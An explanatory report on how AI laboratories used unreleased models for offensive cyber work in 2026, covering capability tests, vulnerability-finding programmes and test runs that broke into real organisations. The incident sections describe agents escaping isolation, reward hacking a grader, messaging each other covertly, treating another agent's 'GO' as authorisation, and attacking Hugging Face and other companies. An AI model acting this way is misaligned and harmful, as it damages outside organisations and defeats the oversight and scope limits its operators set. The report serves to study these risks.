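# Norms for AI laboratories using unreleased models in offensive cyber operations

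## Offensive cyber work and unreleased models: the basic terms

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually have a new model running weeks or months before they make it generally available. Until then it is an unreleased model, though selected partners may have access. The most capable unreleased models can find flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. Laboratories have them do this partly to measure how dangerous the models are and partly to get the flaws fixed.

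Offensive cyber work means using an attacker's methods to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems, with or without the owner's consent. The term covers both a consultant whom a bank pays to break into its systems and a thief who breaks in uninvited. Norms for AI laboratories have to distinguish between such cases, and most of the terms for doing so come from ordinary computer security.

### The vocabulary, in one example

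A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. For example, a clinic's online booking program has a vulnerability if a patient can see someone else's medical record by changing one digit in the page's address. The US standards agency NIST defines the term more broadly, to include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, the clinic also has a vulnerability if its receptionist resets passwords by phone without checking who is calling.

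The flaw is a zero-day as long as the software company doesn't know about it. (In NIST's glossary, the term refers to an attack that uses such a flaw, but security people use it for both.) The flaw stops being a zero-day once the company learns of it, but the clinic stays exposed until someone writes a fix and the clinic installs it. Well-meaning finders therefore normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company privately and publishing details only after a fix or an agreed delay.

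An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. For the clinic, it could be a ten-line script that counts through the record numbers and saves every page. Exploiting hardened software is much more difficult. An attacker may know of a flaw and still be far from a working exploit, and often has to chain several flaws together so that each one makes it possible to exploit the next.

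If the clinic is worried about its booking site, it can hire a firm to attack the site and find weaknesses. An attack made for this purpose with the owner's permission is called a penetration test. The systems and actions that the permission covers are its scope. The testers might be allowed to attack the booking site but not the payroll system, and to open one record as proof of access but not to copy the rest.

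Suppose a trainer installs the booking program on a spare machine, hides a line of nonsense text in a fake patient record, and challenges students to retrieve it. This is a capture-the-flag exercise, and AI laboratories use many of them because success is easy to score. The spare machine should sit in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems, so that a student who goes beyond the exercise cannot reach the real clinic.

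Safeguards, finally, are the filters and monitoring that block misuse of a released model. A chatbot should refuse a member of the public who asks for the ten-line script. Testers often work without these protections because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, sometimes one made for the purpose. They do this to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

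### Five activities

The same ten-line script can be used in a penetration test or to steal medical records. To tell these uses apart, one has to ask whose system the script touches, whether the system's owner agreed, and what effect the script has. The same questions distinguish five things that laboratories have done with their models, intentionally or not.

| Activity | Whose system | Owner's agreement | Effect |
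|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the laboratory's own systems | The laboratory's | Yes | Flaws come to light; the laboratory's own services may suffer |
| Studying copies of other people's software | A copy on the laboratory's machines | Often nobody has asked the maker | No live system changes, but the laboratory may now know a flaw in every installed copy |
| Capability tests in practice networks | A network that exists for the test | Yes | None outside, provided the sandbox holds |
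| Threat intelligence | Mostly the laboratory's own records and public sources | Attackers have not agreed to being watched | Knowledge about attackers, their tools and plans |
| Entering a stranger's live system | A third party's | No | Exposed data, disruption, the cost of investigation and repair |

Work on one's own systems is the easiest to justify. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks having a range of leading models search a test version of its research platform for configuration mistakes. The models found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a larger effort of this kind, an internal "security sprint" in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own defences.

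In the clinic example, studying a copy means installing the booking program at home and taking it apart. No patient's record is at risk during this work. But whoever finds the flaw then has a way into every clinic that runs the program, and none of those clinics had a say. A test of a model's capabilities can also uncover new flaws unintentionally. OpenAI built a test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, to see whether its unreleased model Astra could exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, which the company then had to report to the software's maintainers.

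Other boundaries are just as easy to cross. Threat intelligence means collecting and analysing information about attackers, but an analyst who traces an intruder to a server may be tempted to log in and look around. That would be hacking back, which means entering or disrupting an attacker's systems without permission in response to an attack. Hacking back belongs in the last row of the table even when the motive is good. A capability test also belongs there if the sandbox fails, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

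### What the models can now do

The best single measure of current ability comes from Zero Energy, the hardest "cyber range" (a simulated organisation's network) that AISI has built. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Earlier ranges, by contrast, contained a weak path that the builders had left for the model to discover. Designing, building and securing Zero Energy took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

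GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI had called Astra, took over the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

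Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that limit what one can infer from the result. The cyber safeguards were off. No security team was watching the network, so a 15-hour run could proceed undisturbed. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. The last two are good reasons not to read the result as a success rate against real companies, which have staff who can notice an intruder and don't have to provide that extra access.

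The missing safeguards mean, as AISI stresses, that the result does not describe what a member of the public could do with the released model. But a laboratory's own testers often run a model without safeguards. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. A test without safeguards is the relevant one for judging what a laboratory's model can do before release.

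### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Laboratories sort abilities like these into levels that determine which precautions the laboratories must take. OpenAI's levels come up most often in the events of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, and a model reaches each one by meeting either of two conditions.

OpenAI rates a model as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI has also described this level more concretely as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

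A model reaches the Critical level, a large step beyond High, if it can do either of two things. It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model finds security flaws nobody has found yet* presents these as two parts of a single requirement, but OpenAI joins them with "or". OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

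The requirements for the two levels also take effect at different times. For a High model, OpenAI requires strong protection against theft during development, but protections against misuse only before outside users get access. Large-scale internal use requires safeguards against the model acting in unintended ways. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should also halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection.

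That clause became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the others. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model with Critical capability and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt depends on whether controls written during those weeks count as the missing standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. The definitions above come from the April 2025 version, which the company was still applying in September.

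A capability level describes what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will stay within its scope. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up decoy targets around very hard exploit tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests run without production safeguards, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and they cover only one way a model might leave its scope, but they are a reason to assess ability and conduct separately.

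### The months before release

For offensive work, the weeks before a model's release are in some ways more delicate than the release itself, which gets most of the public attention. The model is least understood during those weeks. In Astra's case, more than three weeks passed between the first warning and a firm rating, and OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do. Safeguards are often off, for the reasons already given, and few outsiders know that the model exists, let alone what it is being used for. Many of the promises laboratories make are tied to release, so they may not cover internal use, meaning a laboratory's use of its own model for its own purposes.

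In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR observed there that most laboratories' safety policies centred on testing a model before launch. Such testing suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful model can endanger people who never use it. METR named three ways this could happen before launch: someone could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while working as an autonomous agent. Testing just before release comes too late for the second and third risks, and testing at any time does little about theft. The risk of theft is also the hardest to remove, because a company that stops using a model remains a target for as long as it stores the files.

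METR called pre-release testing necessary but insufficient. It also asked laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, to secure and monitor models during development, and to disclose how they manage these risks. It accepted that disclosure might sometimes have to wait, comparing this to zero-day vulnerabilities, which responsible finders do not announce immediately.

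The third danger materialized in the summer of 2026. The models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI identified only as "pre-release", all with their cyber refusals reduced for an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face; they got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This is not evidence about theft or misuse by staff, so METR's case on those dangers still depends on its reasoning. The episode also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because earlier testing means having a less familiar model work on attacks with its refusals reduced, and the harm occurred under those conditions. The advice is sound only if labs also meet METR's other request, for monitoring and control during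 development.

OpenAI has since moved much closer to METR's position. After the break-in, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.) Ideally, that documentation would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still building towards this.

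## What laboratories have done with models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described using unreleased models to look for flaws in other people's software. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the two companies. In the table below, "stated" means that the laboratory made the claim, "reported" means that a journalist did, and "inferred" means that no one has made it explicitly but the dates leave little other explanation.

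| Work | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searches open-source code, and closed-source programs offline, with Claude Mythos Preview | Weeks before the announcement of 7 April 2026 | Stated |
| Selected partners search their own software with Mythos Preview | From several weeks before 7 April | Stated; one partner's results reported |
| OpenAI studies Chrome's V8, a mobile operating system, a database and an operating-system kernel with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Before the launch of 10 August | Findings stated, timing inferred |
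| OpenAI's testers attack a hardened browser and operating system with Astra | Before 1 September | Stated |
| OpenAI searches the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber | Before the launch of 5 November | Findings stated, unreleased status reported |
| OpenAI searches Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber | Before 5 November, some of it before 27 October | Findings stated, timing inferred |

"Release" is ambiguous for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's two cyber models, because only users approved by the laboratory got access at launch. Anthropic called Mythos Preview "unreleased" in the announcement itself. For all three models, the launch date marks when approved customers joined the laboratory and a few early partners in using them.

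### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks when it announced the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of security work in that period by a small team of Anthropic researchers. Most of the company's existing tests had become too easy for the model. The team also wanted to find flaws that nobody had published, because a model cannot have memorised a bug that no one knew about. The search for zero-days was therefore a capability test as well as a security project, and a laboratory that tests its models this way will end up holding real zero-days even if that is not its aim.

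The researchers put a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy read the code and ran the program to test suspected flaws. If it found one, it wrote a report with a working demonstration. A final copy filtered out trivial results.

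The team also worked on closed-source software, whose makers don't publish the code. It did this offline and, according to Carlini and colleagues, in line with each maker's bug bounty programme. These programmes reward outsiders who report flaws and usually set rules for what they may do. They give general permission in advance, but makers who wrote their rules for human researchers may not have considered a model like this.

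Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The model improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

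Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a rule that applied only to models trained for cyber work would have missed it. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. There is no sign that anyone misused this capability. But METR's warning about employees secretly misusing a model before launch rests on the assumption that an ordinary employee could do serious damage with one, and on this evidence that assumption is sound.

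Anthropic has also used its models to test its own sandboxes, and in May it committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future.

Outsiders could check very little of the April account at the time. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had written the document by April. That is good evidence of what Anthropic knew and when, but not of how it found the flaw or what else it may have done with it.

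### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which selected organisations would use Mythos Preview for defensive work. The eleven outside launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

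The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include searching code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing their source code, and penetration testing. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's delivery and protection services, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. For comparison, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus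 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks.

Anthropic used a model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the scan's error rates. The scan produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those.

| Result of the review | Number | Share of the 1,752 |
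|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, of any severity | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |

About one report in ten was wrong, and the model often overrated the severity of the real ones. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and estimated that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. That estimate holds only if the unreviewed reports resemble the reviewed ones. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that Anthropic sends the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers, so the remaining reports may be less severe and the true figure lower. Even a lower figure would mean a very large number of serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on.

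The partners' total of ten thousand is harder to judge, since each partner counted its own findings. According to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said it scanned more than 130 products in a month and found 75 real vulnerabilities, compared with its usual five to ten. It had since patched all of them. But the company had access to OpenAI's cyber models as well as Mythos Preview, so the increase can't be credited to either one alone, and some of it may come from scanning so many products at once.

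In the same update Anthropic said it had still not released Mythos Preview generally because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It had nevertheless given access to its own staff and some 50 partner organisations, arguing that other developers would soon have models as capable and that the defenders of the most important software needed a head start. The argument is reasonable as long as the partners keep the model secure and fix flaws faster than attackers find them. The second condition was already in doubt in May, when Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

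Anthropic has since made the arrangement permanent. On 6 October, it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access for security professionals, and said that Glasswing members would move to the tier called Specialized Access. The tiers cover current models and "new models moving forward".

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI said in 2025 that its internal models had found flaws in open-source code. By June 2026 it was running a programme called Daybreak, which gives defenders access to its models and tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the company's use of its models to find and patch critical flaws in browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems. The Hacker News (2026) listed some of the results, including 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system and 24 exploits for the kernel, or core, of Linux. These exploits gave an attacker with an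 ordinary account more control over the machine than the account should allow. The list credits Daybreak as a whole and doesn't distinguish work with unreleased models from work with released ones.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained further to find zero-days, develop exploits and refuse less. On an internal test of advanced requests, such as requests to develop a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

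In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the post that launched the model, the company wrote that it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber extensively on selected software since training ended. As the results appear in the launch post, OpenAI must have done the work before the launch. It reported these findings:

- two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 that an attacker could use together
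- at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system
- three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database
- more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating-system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges.

OpenAI named only one affected product, V8, for which Google issued a fix and a public identifier, CVE-2026-15903. The only evidence for the other findings is OpenAI's own account, although there is good reason to withhold product names while makers are still working on fixes. Some customers also had access to the model before launch. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

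OpenAI reported much larger numbers for GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of GPT-6 Astra that it launched on 5 November and rated Critical. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the day before the launch, describes an automated system that searches for vulnerabilities, checks them, tries to exploit them and drafts fixes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), OpenAI reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's customer prices. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts this at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw and describes the model as unreleased, which fits the dates.

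All 948 exploits are for local privilege escalation, which means they give full control of a machine to an attacker who already has some access to it. They cannot, on their own, be used to break into a Linux server from the internet. They are still valuable to intruders, who often start with limited access, such as one employee's stolen password. At least ten of the techniques were new, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), and human researchers reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers. It matters how many of the other exploits worked on flaws that the maintainers had not yet heard about, because OpenAI holds secret, working attacks on those flaws until the maintainers learn of them.

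The models probably improved a great deal in the five months between the 24 Linux exploits from June and the later 948. But the roughly fortyfold increase doesn't show that they became forty times better, because the count also depends on how much a laboratory spends on searching, and a $1.2 million run may have found more exploits because the search was more extensive.

OpenAI says that it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI also judged 30 known issues to be more serious than earlier assessments had suggested, and Mozilla then began applying fixes. Mozilla's security advisory of 27 October, nine days before the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, credited OpenAI staff with some of the vulnerabilities. This confirms that OpenAI was reporting Firefox flaws before the model reached customers, but EconoTimes points out that the advisory gives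 no total to compare with OpenAI's 81. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) also reports a critical vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used compression library.

OpenAI had all of these totals by launch day, so they describe pre-launch work. Customers began using the model afterwards, starting with selected members of Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

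### The delay of Astra

OpenAI made several separate decisions to hold back parts of its work on Astra in the summer of 2026, though press accounts often describe a single pause. The two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training. On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer than two weeks. It restarted a large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

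The Next Web reported these as a single pause of roughly two weeks in August, caused by the break-in and ending with the restart on 28 August. In fact, the restarted run had waited longer than two weeks, and Astra's capabilities prompted the decision of 7 August. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underlined their urgency, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI expected the new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training.

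Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI accepted the disadvantages of a delay and announced it while the evidence was still uncertain.

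Offensive work with Astra continued during the delay. OpenAI ran further evaluations after 7 August to find out whether the model was Critical. Its assessment, published on 1 September, included tests in which experts used Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, OpenAI reports that the model found unknown flaws and built an attack in which opening a file led to commands running on the host computer. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account. A laboratory that suspects a model of dangerous cyber abilities has to test it harder to be sure, so there can be a lot of offensive use while development is paused.

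### Other developers

Google has access to a competitor's unreleased model as a Glasswing partner. It also has its own AI agent, Big Sleep, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities in real software. A discovery by Big Sleep is evidence of pre-release use only if the model behind the agent was still unreleased at the time.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications do not show what Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do with their own models, and those companies may have made statements of their own. Any of them with a capable enough model could search a copy of Linux or Firefox in the same way, and the software's makers would not know until someone reported a flaw.

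### Live systems without the owner's consent

Nothing in the two companies' statements or the press coverage of them shows a laboratory deliberately using an unreleased model against a live system without the system owner's consent. In the cases above, the laboratories worked on copies, or the systems' owners took part. The penetration testing that Anthropic expected under Glasswing may well have touched live systems, but the partners would have been testing their own systems.

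The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to a laboratory deliberately using an unreleased model in an offensive operation. It involved a pre-release model and a live system, and Hugging Face had not agreed to it, but OpenAI says that nobody told the models to attack the company. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's models breached three real companies during testing. These events show that unreleased models have entered other organizations' systems, which is serious regardless of intent, but they don't show that a laboratory chose to do this.

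Intent is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. A victim's records can show that someone broke in, when, and what they touched, but not whether a person at the laboratory named the target or the model went there unprompted. The evidence for that is in the model's instructions and run logs, which the laboratory holds. A victim would need the laboratory's cooperation or a court order to test a claim that the intrusion was accidental.

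### What silence can show

Laboratories chose to publish almost everything described above. A post about thousands of fixed vulnerabilities shows off a new model and reassures the public. A laboratory gains nothing comparable by announcing a search that found no vulnerabilities, an exploit it has kept for later use, or an attack on someone who never agreed to it. The public record therefore probably contains most of the flattering cases and few of the others, so its generally reassuring tone is weak evidence about the work laboratories don't publish.

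That doesn't make silence worthless. It counts against a suspicion to the extent that the conduct would have come to light if it had happened. Call the initial probability of the conduct *p*, and the chance that it would have become public by now *d*. If nothing has become public, and there are no false reports to worry about, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a certain laboratory has deliberately attacked a stranger's live system. If 90% of such attacks become public, the absence of any public report should reduce the suspicion to about 1%. If only 30% do, it should fall to about 7%. The numbers are invented, but they show that most of the disagreement about how to interpret the lack of reports is about *d*, the probability that an attack becomes public.

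For attacks on live systems, the chance that the activity becomes public, *d*, is probably well above zero. The victim or a hosting company may notice, or an employee who objects may report it. A long campaign of careless intrusions would be hard to hide, so the lack of any report is some evidence that no laboratory has run one. It is weaker evidence against a single quiet intrusion by a very capable model, which would be easier to hide. For work on copies, *d* is close to zero unless the laboratory discloses it, because a container with no network connection leaves no trace on anyone else's machine.

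A laboratory that intends to publish its findings may still have to wait months to do so. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, a finder publishes a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. Even if every laboratory followed this convention, much of the work they did with unreleased models this autumn would not yet be public in early December.

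## Test runs that broke into real organisations in 2026

Several models attacked the live systems of outside organisations during tests in 2026. In each case, testers had given the model an ordinary security exercise, and it searched for the answer on those systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a flag, the hidden text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI was running the benchmark in July to estimate the full cyber ability of several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to Internal Model 1, a research model for internal use only. OpenAI had first called this model "pre-release", but on 28 July OpenAI (2026) explained that it was a prototype the company had never intended to release, so promises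 tied to release would never have covered it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as unreleased, played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber refusals and left out the classifiers that block high-risk cyber work by customers. It also did not run, on these tests, its software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Running the benchmark with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software also made a model far less likely to attack infrastructure, in some comparisons by a factor of more than 100.

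After the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several of its server clusters, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and, by OpenAI's count, used four accounts on four public services. The models took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI as well. Hugging Face's security staff detected and contained the intrusion on their side before they knew where it came from. OpenAI started shutting down the test runs on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own network.

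Much of this activity could not have improved the models' scores. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's public code and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

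OpenAI says a main cause was reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). It also cites the agents' persistence with tasks that looked impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. One agent realised that its task did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused on ethical grounds to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The agents could evidently recognise the limits of their task, but many treated another agent's message as permission to exceed them.

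### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several laboratories.

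In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also did not limit where it could search. Anthropic had left out its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring, but the three models in the July report still had their safety training. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

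| Model | Status | Harm to outsiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A snapshot from before the finished model | Administrator access to a third party's machine; stolen credentials; one person's details read | The run used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | In tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data exposed; user records changed or deleted | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
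| Mythos 5 | Available by invitation only | Malicious code ran on 15 outside systems; the model entered a security company's live database | The repository removed the code; the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Not intended for general release | One company's application compromised; files downloaded and a remote-control program installed | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

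The Opus 4.6 snapshot accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked a machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic worries less about this case than the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for less than an hour and ran on 15 systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. This was lucky, because ordinary developers could also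 have installed it. The internal research model's assigned target shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company's application.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the activity. Silence from potential victims is therefore weaker evidence that no break-in happened, even for attacks on live systems.

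### The same tests at OpenAI and Meta

Other laboratories' models also broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models, which it did not name, had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Jyoti Mann, who broke the story, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and wrote that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta released that model in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Without a date for the test,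 we can't tell whether the model was still unreleased at the time.

There were probably fewer victims than disclosures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the main incident to one test scenario, in which models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Anthropic also found signs that someone had entered the victim's system before Opus 4.7 did, and suspects that other AI models were responsible. If so, models from more than one laboratory broke into the same poorly protected company during tests, and none of the laboratories knew at the time.

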